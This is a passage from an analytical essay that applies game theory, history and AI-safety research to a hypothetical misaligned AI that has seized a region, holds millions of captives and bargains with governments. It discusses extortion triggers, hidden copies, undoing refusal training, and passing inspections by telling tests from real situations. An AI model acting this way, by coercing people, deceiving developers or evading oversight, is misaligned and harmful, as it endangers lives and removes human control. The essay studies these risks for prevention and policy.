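Inspectors who examined the AI after such a change would still not know what it had done beforehand. It might have left instructions with another system or kept a copy of its old self. The change could also be temporary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals if it acquired very powerful AI, notes that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse requests. An AI that has escaped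 its developers presumably has its own weights. An AI that really had come to value keeping promises wouldn't want to undo the change, but a government would first have to establish that it had come to value this.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied which outcomes become possible when each side can read the other's decision-making exactly. They usually start with the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, the AI and the government each choose whether to hold back or attack. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first, then the government's.

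| | Government holds back | Government attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the government holds back, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the government attacks, the AI gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so does the government. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

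In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player hands in a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. Suppose both hand in the program "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack." The programs match, so both hold back and each player gets 3. If the AI hands in anything else, the government's program detects the difference and attacks, so the AI gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, which makes this a program equilibrium. It works in a single encounter, without reputation or an outside enforcer.

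Oesterheld (2018) points out in *Robust program equilibrium* that requiring an exact match makes this arrangement fragile. Two programs that behave identically but differ by a single space would attack each other. To avoid this, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give computer-checked proofs for a version in which the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length.

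When two such programs meet, each seems to need the other to decide first. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. It shows that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs hold back. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and hold back, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both hold back. Both programs find the proof if the length limit is large enough. Such a program never holds back against one that attacks it, provided that the proof system proves only true statements.

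Programs can also simulate each other, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes. One such program holds back with a small fixed probability, say 5%, without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another. With a 5% probability, the chain ends after 20 steps on average, when one program holds back without simulating, and every earlier program in the chain copies that choice.

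Readable code can support extortion just as well. An AI could publish a program that harms the captives if the government refuses and spares them if it complies. If the government could verify this program, p would be 1 and r would be 0. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive to make. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that language models playing games of this kind wrote programs with cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies.

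Only the AI has to be readable for its threat or promise to be credible. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the AI would hold back only if it could also verify that the government would. That is hard to verify, because a government can't be read like a program and a cabinet can change its mind overnight.

### What inspectors could actually see

An AI built from a neural network has no short program for inspectors to read. They could copy its weights and still not know what it would do. Leskelä compares the problem to biology, where scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still mostly don't understand how it works. The AI's decisions may also depend on its memories, its other programs and messages from its copies, none of which are in the weights.

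Duclaux and colleagues study players who can only partly read each other's programs. They show that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but behaves differently, and players don't randomise, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, in which nobody reads anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack, just as they would without inspection. Inspection helps only if it reveals something about behaviour that the AI can't fake.

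If inspectors can't look inside the AI and see only how it responds to a set of test situations, it can behave well in those and differently in all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if the AI can't distinguish the real situation from a test. That would be very hard to arrange in a partial takeover, because the AI could confirm that a concession was real by watching the armies leave.

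An imperfect inspection can still change a government's decision. With the earlier figures for the harm and the concession, the government should comply if p − r is above 0.2. Suppose p is 0.6 and the government puts the chance that the AI would harm the captives after a concession, r, at 0.5. The government should then refuse. Now suppose an inspection passes every AI that would keep its word and 40% of those that wouldn't. If the AI passes, r falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the government should comply. But if the inspection passes 90% of the AIs that wouldn't keep their word, r falls only to about 0.47 and the government should still refuse.

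### Committing before the other side does

The order of commitments can matter as much as their credibility. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides bargaining into the periods before and after both sides know each other's commitments. In the first period, each side can make a commitment, prepare further, or open and close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. The model concerns two AIs and assumes that their commitments are fully credible. This is a much easier case than an AI facing a government, but the point about timing applies to both.

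Suppose the government can bind itself never to concede, perhaps by a law that would take months to repeal. The law helps only if the AI learns of it before installing a trigger. The AI then has no reason to install one, because it would lose 15 by harming the captives and gain nothing. If the AI has already installed a trigger that it can't remove, the law guarantees the worst outcome, in which the government loses 100 and the AI loses 15.

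This gives the AI a reason not to find out whether the government has already bound itself. It could install the trigger early and ignore all news from parliament. Let x be the chance that the government is already bound. The AI gains 20 from the trigger if the government can still concede and loses 15 if it can't, for an average of 20 − 35x. Installing the trigger without checking is better than doing nothing if x is below about 57%. To deter this, governments would need to pass the law before any takeover and make sure that every AI knew about it.

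A government that can't yet bind itself could also close a channel of information by refusing to inspect any trigger the AI builds, hoping that the AI won't bother to build one if it expects nobody to look. In the model, this is risky because the other side may be doing the same. An elected government would also find it difficult if its citizens were sending videos from the captive region.

Committing early also means committing with less information. An AI that sets its demands before it understands the government may ask for more than the government can give, and its trigger would then kill people without getting the AI what it demanded. Waiting has a disadvantage too. If the AI knows that the government always checks the AI's position before committing to its own, it can ask for more, since the government is probably planning to adjust to what it finds.

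### Third parties and collateral

People make promises credible by signing contracts that courts enforce, but an AI and a government have no court above them. A body strong enough to punish an AI that was holding off several armies could probably also free the captives, and the governments would ask it to do that instead.

Leskelä therefore concentrates on an arbitrator that only checks intentions. It would need far more computing power than the parties it was judging, and the parties could build it together so that neither could secretly bias it. Governments in a hostage crisis would hardly have time to build one. They might instead use an AI they already trusted, if it was similar enough to the hostile one to understand it. But the similarity would also make them wonder whether it was siding with the hostile AI.

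*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how intermediaries fail in cryptocurrency markets, where large sums depend on automated commitments. An intermediary can take bribes to misreport what a participant's program is, and no single participant can prove it. Cryptography can remove some of the need to trust intermediaries by proving that a declared program produced a given output. In 2023 such proofs worked for neural networks up to about the size of GPT-2, a small early language model, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. Faster proofs would still not show that the AI's drones obeyed the declared program. An automated contract that depends on whether the captives have water also needs someone to report truthfully whether they do.

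The less demanding method is to monitor behaviour and penalise breaches. Sun and colleagues warn that this fails when the gain from one breach can far exceed the penalty. Patell and Guest find the same problem with collateral, which is valuables that a third party holds and the owner loses if it breaks its word. In their model, a state that would like to exploit its power holds back only if it values the collateral at least as much as what it could gain. They also ask when the owner should get the collateral back, since it could wait until then to attack. And a state powerful enough to threaten its rivals might take the collateral by force.

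Their most practical suggestion is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, and the arrangement could last indefinitely because the United States could still use them. An AI that runs partly in data centres in other countries has already given their governments similar collateral.

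Suppose those data centres are worth 80 to the AI and it would gain 50 by breaking its promise to the captives. If the governments would certainly destroy the data centres in response, the AI keeps its promise. If it thinks they have only an even chance of doing so in time, it expects to lose 40 and breaks it. So a demand to leave the data centres running doesn't by itself weaken the promise that comes with it, unlike a demand to stand down the forces that could destroy them.

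An AI might try to show that it will keep its word by making a sacrifice, such as scrapping a thousand drones. Patell and Guest explain why this is weak evidence. A state that plans to exploit its rivals later has even more to gain from avoiding a war now than a peaceful state does, so it would sacrifice at least as much to look peaceful. A treacherous AI would likewise scrap the drones. Collateral is better evidence because the AI loses it only if it breaks its word.

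Humans could also put something in escrow for the AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes paying a misaligned AI but keeping most of the payment in escrow until people can judge whether it really cooperated. This makes the humans' promise more credible, but the AI has to trust whoever judges its cooperation.

### Why a promise is harder to bind than a threat

A threat can be about a single act, such as closing the water valves if a signal stops. A promise to do no harm and make no further demands has to rule out an open-ended list of acts, including ones nobody has thought of yet. An AI that left the water on could still cut off the power, withhold medicine or let an epidemic spread.

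A promise can be harder to prove than a threat even if each device is equally reliable. Suppose the AI has three triggers, and the government thinks each has an independent 50% chance of being real. The threat works if at least one is real, which has a probability of 87.5%. Now suppose the AI promises not to use three different means of harming people, and each is blocked by its own device, again with an independent 50% chance of being real. The promise is secure only if all three devices are real, which has a probability of 12.5%. An AI with many ways to hurt people can therefore make credible threats with devices that are too unreliable to secure its promises.

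A promise also has to cover every system that could do the harm. Patell and Guest say that a rival would have to verify that the United States' known AI systems can't or won't attack, and that the country has no powerful hidden ones. To rule out hidden systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing hardware across the country. In a partial takeover, they would have to search territory that the AI controls, and a copy might also be running in a rented data centre elsewhere. A hidden copy can make a threat more credible, because governments that suspect one exists may expect punishment even after destroying the AI they know about.

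Successors make this worse, because an AI that is sincerely bound may later help build a better one that isn't. Patell and Guest consider a guarantee under which each system refuses to help create a successor unless the successor has the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely difficult, since nobody can yet reliably steer the behaviour of even one system. They also think it would be dangerous, because it could permanently lock in badly chosen principles. Technologies the AI invents could also do the harm without its further help, so the guarantee might have to cover those too.

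Even a small chance that a restrained AI will later turn aggressive can give a rival reason to attack it now. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival should refrain from attacking only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no more than the loss from war now divided by the loss from being overrun later. If war now is a loss of 100 and being overrun is a loss of 10,000, this limit is 1%. It would be hard to show that an AI that retrains itself has less than a 1% chance of turning aggressive.

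Leskelä comes to the opposite conclusion about AIs dealing with each other, and expects cooperative commitments to be much easier to make than threats. Most methods of proof need some work from the other side, which has little reason to help someone threaten it. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draw up a binding contract to kill the hostages, and a jointly built arbitrator could also refuse to certify extortion. Governments would similarly lend inspectors and instruments to help an AI prove a promise, but not a threat. Leskelä makes an exception for crude automatic mechanisms, and in a partial takeover this exception probably matters more than the rule, because an AI with captives can build and demonstrate such mechanisms without anyone's help.

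An AI could make its promise easier to prove by promising less. Patell and Guest point out that a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect whether an attack has happened, which either side might try to fake. A weapon that shuts down outside a certain area only has to determine its own location. An AI could let inspectors fit its drones with a location lock of this kind, or let the governments install their own flow meters in the region's water mains. These measures would show that it was keeping particular promises, though it could still do harm in ways they didn't cover.

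Automation can enforce a promise as well. Patell and Guest describe a switch that cuts the power to a state's own military data centres if sensors detect that it has attacked first. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In a partial takeover, governments could connect the flow meters to the power supply of the data centres on their soil, so that the AI would lose the use of those computers if the captives' water stopped.

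The AI would worry that a burst pipe could set this off, or that a government might sabotage the pumps to get rid of it, so both sides would need to trust the meters. The arrangement is still probably the best available for a promise about water, because governments would control the switch and could test it themselves. It would stop working once the AI had enough computers elsewhere.

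## Whether the AI would keep its word after a concession

An AI that can't bind itself to a promise may still keep it if the AI gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Suppose the governments have left the data centres running and stood down their forces. The AI could now divert the captives' electricity to its own computers, or repeat the threat with a new demand. Its main selfish reason to do neither is the value of its later dealings with the governments.

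### When keeping a promise pays

In repeated play, a side that reneges gains something at once and loses the benefit of later dealings. Let G be the one-time gain and v the value of continued dealings in each later period. Let δ be the discount factor, which is how much a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now. The AI does at least as well by keeping its promise when

**G ≤ v × δ / (1 − δ)**

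The right-hand side adds up v over all future periods, discounting each period once more than the one before.

Suppose the AI would gain 30 by reneging, its dealings with the governments are worth 5 a month to it, and its monthly discount factor δ is 0.9. Next month's dealings are worth 4.5 to it today, the following month's 4.05, and so on, for a total of 45. That is more than 30, so the AI keeps its word. Now add a 20% chance each month that the AI stops needing humans, perhaps because it has finished its own chip factory. Future dealings are worth something to the AI only while it still needs humans, so the factor falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the total falls to about 13. The AI now gains more by reneging, so it does. On these figures, it keeps its word only if the monthly chance is below about 5%.

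The formula also assumes that one breach ends the dealings permanently. Governments whose citizens were still captive would struggle to refuse all further deals. If they refused for only six months, the AI would lose about 21 instead of 45, and it would renege even if it expected to need those governments forever. Holding captives therefore reduces what the AI loses by breaking its promises about them.

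For the prospect of future dealings to deter the AI from breaking its word, the governments also have to survive the breach. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again, however often, doesn't restrain them, because a dead man can't retaliate. A concession that let the AI destroy the governments in one attack would likewise leave them unable to punish it.

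### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

Fearon's best-known argument about broken promises is that a shift in relative power can lead to war even when both sides know exactly what the other wants and would like to avoid fighting. This can happen because the side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more later.

Suppose the governments and the AI dispute resources worth 100 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The governments have a 70% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance in the second period, when the AI will have more robots. If the two sides fight now, the governments expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130, and the AI expects 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. Peace would leave the full 200 to share, so a deal that gave the governments 140 and the AI 60 would be better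 for both.

The governments can't trust the AI to keep that deal. It can give them at most the whole 100 in the first period, so it would still owe them 40 in the second. By then, fighting would get them only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so they would have to accept whatever the AI left them. If the AI makes the demands, it will leave them nothing. The best deal they can trust is therefore worth 100, and they do better by fighting now, which is worth 130.

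Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses a more generous test, based only on what the rising side could get by fighting later, regardless of who makes the demands. In the second period the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it might credibly leave the governments up to 20. The best deal would then be worth 120, which is still less than 130. In general, Powell finds, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides save by not fighting. Here what the AI can get by fighting rises from 50 to 80, while peace saves only 20.

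Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. A power shift therefore mainly threatens the AI's promise to make no further demands. An AI might leave the captives alone for years and still ask for more each time its position improved.

The captives also change the calculation. Suppose that fighting now would probably get many of them killed, which the governments count as a further loss of 40, and that a deal would keep them alive. Fighting is then worth 90 to the governments, so they accept the deal, worth 100, even though they know that further demands will leave them with nothing in the second period.

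### Whether time would favour the AI

Goldstein applies this argument to AI and concludes that humanity can't trust an AI to stick to a bargain made today. He gives three reasons to expect AIs to become stronger. Models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. AIs may also improve themselves by doing AI research, in a loop that could make their power grow very fast. Citing the political scientist Jack Levy, Goldstein adds that a fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one because it leaves the declining side less time to find allies or build up strength.

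These are good reasons to expect AI in general to improve, but they are less convincing for a single AI that holds one region. It would need chips, and the governments would probably still control most of the factories that make them. The governments would also have their own improving AIs. If the governments' power grew relative to the AI's, the roles in the example would be reversed. The AI would have a reason to use its leverage before losing it, and it would doubt the governments' promise to leave it alone later.

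History gives this argument some support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders ran serious risks in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. But Levy, whom Fearon also cites, thinks such fears rarely cause a war by themselves, and Fearon agrees that in 1914 they combined with other causes.

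One remedy is to slow the shift in power. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AIs to improve AIs. The AI might offer these limits itself. Fearon points out that a rising state can have a reason to give away some sources of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. He uses this to explain an old European custom in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too.

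In the two-period example, a peaceful deal becomes believable on Fearon's assumptions if the governments' later chance of winning is at least 40%. An AI might meet this condition by leaving its chip factory half-built. Satellites could confirm that work had stopped, but they couldn't show whether the AI was improving its software to get more out of the chips it already had.

### Concessions that strengthen the AI

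The concession itself can also cause the power shift. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon finds that, besides the worry Pauly describes about looking like an appeaser, the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. If so, Stalin's inability to make a believable promise may have helped cause a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

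An AI could easily demand concessions that would strengthen its position. Goldstein's example is a right to improve itself. He sees no obvious compromise, because even a little improvement would make the AI a little more powerful. A demand to stand down the forces at the border is similar, since those forces deter the AI from cheating.

Small concessions are less dangerous than large ones. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, in which two sides bargain over territory that also gives them military strength. If every small transfer changes the balance of power only slightly, they never fight. The rising side keeps making demands that the other is just willing to accept. Bargaining can break down when a single transfer causes a jump in power, as when one side hands over a mountain pass.

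Powell calculates how much a single concession must raise one side's chance of winning before patient opponents are sure to fight. The threshold is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, and 25 points if it would destroy a fifth. Standing down the whole border force at once could well raise the AI's chance by that much, but closing one observation post would not.

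This result is only partly reassuring for governments, because in the model they avoid war by giving up more and more. No single demand is worth fighting over, so the AI can gain a great deal through a series of them. The governments end up no worse off than if they had fought at the start, but the AI's promise to make no further demands is worthless throughout.

### Instalments, reversible concessions and released captives

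Governments can reduce what the AI gains from a single breach by handing over a concession in parts. Suppose again that future dealings are worth 13 to the AI and that it could gain 30 by reneging once it had the whole concession. If the governments hand over a third at a time, and the AI can gain only 10 by reneging after each part, it does better to keep its word.

Conceding in instalments works for things that the AI uses up, such as a month's supply of electricity. It doesn't work for a withdrawal of troops in three stages, because after the third stage all the troops have gone and the AI can gain the full 30. Leaving the data centres running is a concession by instalments, since the governments can decide every month whether to continue. Instalments also work best without a fixed end, because if both sides know which instalment is the last, the AI has nothing more to wait for once it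 arrives.

If the concession is a troop withdrawal, the governments could try to make it reversible, for example by pulling their forces back a day's journey but keeping them supplied and ready to return. This would somewhat reduce the danger to the AI of a surprise assault, and the governments could still punish a breach. But the easier the concession is to reverse, the less it is worth to the AI, which may insist on something more permanent.

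Another approach is to make future dealings more valuable. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, on the theory that trading partners have more to lose from war. In the monthly example with a 20% chance that the AI stops needing humans, trade would have to be worth about 12 a month instead of 5 for the AI to keep a promise it could gain 30 by breaking. A government might well be unwilling to trade on that scale with an AI that is holding its citizens, and the trade could itself make the AI stronger.

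The most reliable remedy is for the AI to release some of the captives as it receives the concession. In the first example, which combined a strong threat with a weak promise (p = 0.9, r = 0.8, H = 100 and C = 20), the expected loss was 100 from complying and 90 from refusing, so the government should refuse. If the AI frees a quarter of the captives in exchange for the concession, only three-quarters remain in danger. The expected loss from complying falls to 0.8 × 75 + 20 = 80, which is less than 90, so the government should comply.

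The break-even point is one-eighth of the captives, so the AI could get its concession by giving up a small part of its leverage, without anyone trusting it more than before. This calculation depends on C being small. If the concession raises the chance of a complete takeover, the AI might have to free many more people, or even freeing all of them might not be enough. The AI might also stop partway, because releases leave it with fewer hostages to protect it from an assault, and people who get out can tell the governments where its drones are.

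### What a record of restraint is worth

A government that can't rely on any of these arrangements might look at how the AI has treated others. Cebul and colleagues tested the value of such a record in a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens "active measures" if it doesn't. Experts in the story explain that "active measures" means provocations against American forces in the region.

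Cebul and colleagues varied two details at random. Either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. And after dividing another group of islands with Vietnam in 2020, China had either kept to the agreement for five years or pressed Vietnam for more. The table gives the effect of each detail, after adjusting for the other and for respondents' characteristics, such as age, education and party:

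| Respondents' answers | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of a record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| China will carry out its threat if refused (5-point scale) | +0.45 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| China will hold back if the United States concedes (5-point scale) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| The United States should resist (4-point scale) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

Power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, as Cebul and colleagues had predicted. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so a stronger China did better overall. A record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, without noticeably weakening the threat.

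If the two 5-point scales are comparable, Chinese military superiority widened the gap between p and r by about 0.24 points, since it raised p by 0.45 and r by 0.21. A record of restraint, here one kept agreement with a neighbour, widened the gap by about 0.28 points, so it helped China about as much as military superiority did.

The respondents were ordinary citizens who had no responsibility for the outcome, and nobody in the story was holding hostages. Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly. They also point out that more power could backfire if a threat was already highly believable, because it would add little to the threat's credibility and could still make the promise less believable. An AI that could cut off a region's water at any moment might be in that position.

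A new AI would have no five-year record like China's in the story. It could start by honouring small agreements, such as letting food convoys through, but an AI that intended to break an important one would do the same.

Cebul and colleagues distinguish two ways a coercer's record can help. It may show that the coercer has limited aims, or the coercer may find the record too useful to risk losing. Only the second helps against a power shift, and only while the AI still needs people to trust it. The policy behind a record can also change. Cebul and colleagues describe how Otto von Bismarck calmed Germany's neighbours by showing restraint after his victories over Austria and France, and how his successors undid the effect. Retraining could undo an AI's restraint in the same way.

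### Kidnappers and ransomware groups

Criminals can't go to court to enforce a ransom agreement, yet many kidnappers release their hostages after payment. A gang that killed hostages after being paid would discourage other families from paying. In *Kidnap* (2019), a study of the ransom trade, the political economist Anja Shortland finds that nearly all victims come home when specialists working for insurers handle the negotiations. The same firms deal with many kidnappings, so they know which gangs keep their word.

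An AI that promised to release captives in return for a concession might want to keep its word but fear what they would do once free. Schelling discusses a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but expects the victim to identify him to the police. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then punish him for talking by revealing the secret. Several million captives couldn't reassure an AI in this way, and some of them would know a lot about its defences.

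Ransomware groups have a worse record of keeping their word. They usually promise to unlock the victim's files and to delete the data they have stolen. The victim can check within hours whether the files have been unlocked, but nobody can check whether the group has deleted the data, and storing a copy costs almost nothing.

In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners seized the systems of LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups, and found data that victims had paid to have deleted. LockBit depended on repeat business as much as any kidnapping gang does, but its victims couldn't see that it was breaking its word, so its reputation suffered little until the police revealed that it had kept the data.

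In the same month, hackers working with a group called ALPHV, or BlackCat, attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom in bitcoin, as its chief executive, Andrew Witty, confirmed to a Senate committee that May. ALPHV then closed down, apparently without giving a share of the money to the hacker who carried out the attack. In April a second group, RansomHub, demanded another payment for the same data. The promise-keeping condition predicts this outcome, since a group that is about to disband has no future dealings to lose. The case also shows that paying the organisation doesn't necessarily satisfy everyone who can do harm.

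PowerSchool, whose software keeps records for schools across North America, paid a ransom after hackers stole data on students and teachers in December 2024. About five months later, in May 2025, it announced that someone was using the same data to extort individual school districts.

Cases like these seem to have made victims less willing to pay. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware groups, reported that 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019, but only 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Where the attackers had stolen data without locking any files, the figure was 19%. Better backups explain part of the fall, but they don't stop attackers from publishing stolen data.

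An AI that offers to release its captives is making the kind of promise that kidnappers often keep. If it keeps them and promises not to use them as leverage again, it is closer to the LockBit hackers, who kept a copy of their victims' data. Governments would have one advantage over those victims. They would almost certainly notice if the AI cut off a region's water, though they would find it much harder to notice the AI preparing its next demand.

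### An AI that keeps its word for its own reasons

An AI might also keep promises because it values keeping them, even when it gains nothing by doing so. *Honorable AI* describes a hypothetical AI with alien values that keeps its word even in extreme situations. The AI's makers ask it to destroy all attempts to build human-level AI for 1,000 years and otherwise to interfere with human life as little as possible. Afterwards, the AI and humanity split the universe roughly equally. The plan depends entirely on the AI's honour, since an AI powerful enough to destroy all such attempts could ignore the rest of the agreement.

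*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a similar bargain with a young AI that humans could still shut down. Humans would let the AI become superintelligent, and in return it would devote a large share of the universe's resources to a future that people would find wonderful. The essay advises against the deal because the AI wouldn't keep it. It argues that an AI probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake, any more than it will have human-like curiosity.

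The essay is right that honour doesn't follow from intelligence. But companies train AIs on human writing and try to make them honest, and some honesty might survive in an AI whose other goals had gone wrong. An AI that had seized a region would very likely have deceived its developers beforehand, which is evidence against its honesty in general. It's weaker evidence that the AI would break an explicit promise, since many soldiers who deceive their enemies would still respect a truce.

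A government may have reason to concede even if it thinks the AI is probably not honourable. Suppose the AI will punish a refusal with probability 0.9, whether or not it is honourable. After a concession, an honourable AI will certainly spare the captives, but a dishonourable one will still harm them with probability 0.9. If harm to the captives is a loss of H = 100 and the concession itself is a loss of C = 20, the government should comply if it thinks there is more than a 22% chance that the AI is honourable. If the concession makes a complete takeover much more likely, C is far higher and the government needs to be far more confident that the AI is honourable.

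Most recent writing on deals with misaligned AIs concerns systems much less powerful than one that has partly taken over. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Redwood Research proposes paying AIs that secretly work against their developers if they reveal this or stop sabotaging safety research. Redwood expects some to keep such a deal even if people could verify this only years later, because the payment would give them a stake in a future that humans control. Some might also prefer to cooperate for partly moral reasons. But Redwood limits the proposal to AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It expects a powerful AI with unlimited ambitions to ignore the offer and try to take over. An AI that already holds a region and is bargaining with armies is much closer to that kind of AI than to the ones Redwood proposes paying.

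A stake in the future could still give an AI with limited ambitions a reason to keep its word. If it wants only some computers of its own and a guarantee that nobody will switch it off, the governments may be able to give it nearly everything it wants, and reneging would put that at risk for little gain. Its promise would then be believable even if it had no sense of honour, but the governments would need some reason to think its wants were that modest.

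*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* rates three things that humans might get by trading with an AI: useful work is medium to high in value, evidence of misalignment is medium, and a promise not to take over is low to medium, because people would have to discount it heavily. A single copy of the AI can hand over evidence in one conversation, but nearly every copy has to keep a promise not to take over, for a long time and when the stakes are high. The AI's values might also drift in the meantime. An AI could make its promise more convincing by giving up some means of seizing power, for example by revealing a backdoor it had hidden in code, but people couldn't be sure that it had revealed everything.

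The taxonomy therefore recommends deals that both sides can complete and check in the near term. In a partial takeover, an exchange of captives for electricity would qualify, unlike a general promise of peace.

Experiments have so far tested whether an AI will accept a deal, which is easier than testing whether it will keep one. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test of Claude 3 Opus by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let the model object to tasks it disliked instead of lying to them, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted more than 75% of the deals it was offered, and they made the donation. But the money had no more effect than the chance to take its objection to Fish. The model fulfilled its part of the deal by objecting, so it had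 no later opportunity to renege.

In much of this literature, the greater concern is whether humans would keep their word. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* favours promising AIs long-term help, but a reader commented that AI companies can't come close to guaranteeing such promises, and that making them might damage the credibility of human promises in general. Researchers also routinely deceive AIs in safety tests, so an AI has reason to suspect that any offer is another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes rules that would make an imaginary AI company's word more reliable, with some commitments firmer than others. A company could adopt rules like these years before any crisis.

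Governments in a hostage crisis would also have trouble making credible promises. Police negotiators sometimes lie to hostage-takers, and a new president can abandon a predecessor's agreement, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. This makes the AI's own promise less credible, because the AI has less reason to keep its word if it expects the governments to end their dealings with it. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance each month that they will attack regardless of what it does. With the original 5 a month and discount factor of 0.9, its future dealings are then worth only about 4, so it would break its promise for a gain of 5.

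## Whether hidden goals make the threats more or less believable

A government predicting whether an AI will keep its word is partly guessing what the AI wants. If it can't see the AI's ultimate goals, a problem called opacity, it may not know what the AI would lose by harming the captives, and therefore whether the threat is a bluff. It also may not know whether the AI's aims are limited, and therefore whether any concession could satisfy it. These two uncertainties affect the government's decision in different ways.

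### Three kinds of AI

Suppose the government thinks the AI could be one of three types. A bluffer never harms the captives, because it would lose too much by doing so. A limited AI wants something specific, such as its own computers and safety from being shut down, and harms the captives only if the government refuses. An unlimited AI wants everything it can get and harms the captives whether or not the government agrees to its demands.

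The chance of harm after a refusal, p, is then the chance that the AI is either limited or unlimited. The chance of harm after a concession, r, is the chance that it is unlimited. So p − r, the amount by which conceding lowers the danger, equals the chance that the AI is limited. The table compares a government's first estimate with its estimate after some alarming news about the AI:

| | Bluffer | Limited AI | Unlimited AI | p | r | p − r |
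|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| After the news | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Take H = 100 for the harm to the captives and C = 20 for the concession, as before. On the first estimate, the expected loss is 50 from refusing and 40 from complying, so the government should comply. After the news, both have an expected loss of 70. The threat is now more believable, but the government no longer has a reason to give in. C would probably rise too, because an unlimited AI would use the concession to take more, in which case the government should refuse.

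Hidden goals therefore help some AIs and hurt others. A government that could see the AI's goals would concede only to a limited AI, since a bluffer wouldn't carry out its threat and an unlimited AI's promise can't be trusted. On the first estimate, a government that can't see the goals concedes to all three. If it becomes suspicious enough to refuse, only the limited AI is worse off because its goals are hidden, and its captives are harmed because the government misjudged it.

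The three types leave out some possibilities. A bluffer might punish a refusal in order to impress other governments, and an unlimited AI might spare the hostages for a while to collect more concessions. Another AI might keep its hostages alive after a refusal because it still needs them, then kill them once it has what it wanted. Such an AI adds to r but not to p, so each percentage point of probability that the government assigns to facing one reduces the gap by a point.

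### The madman theory

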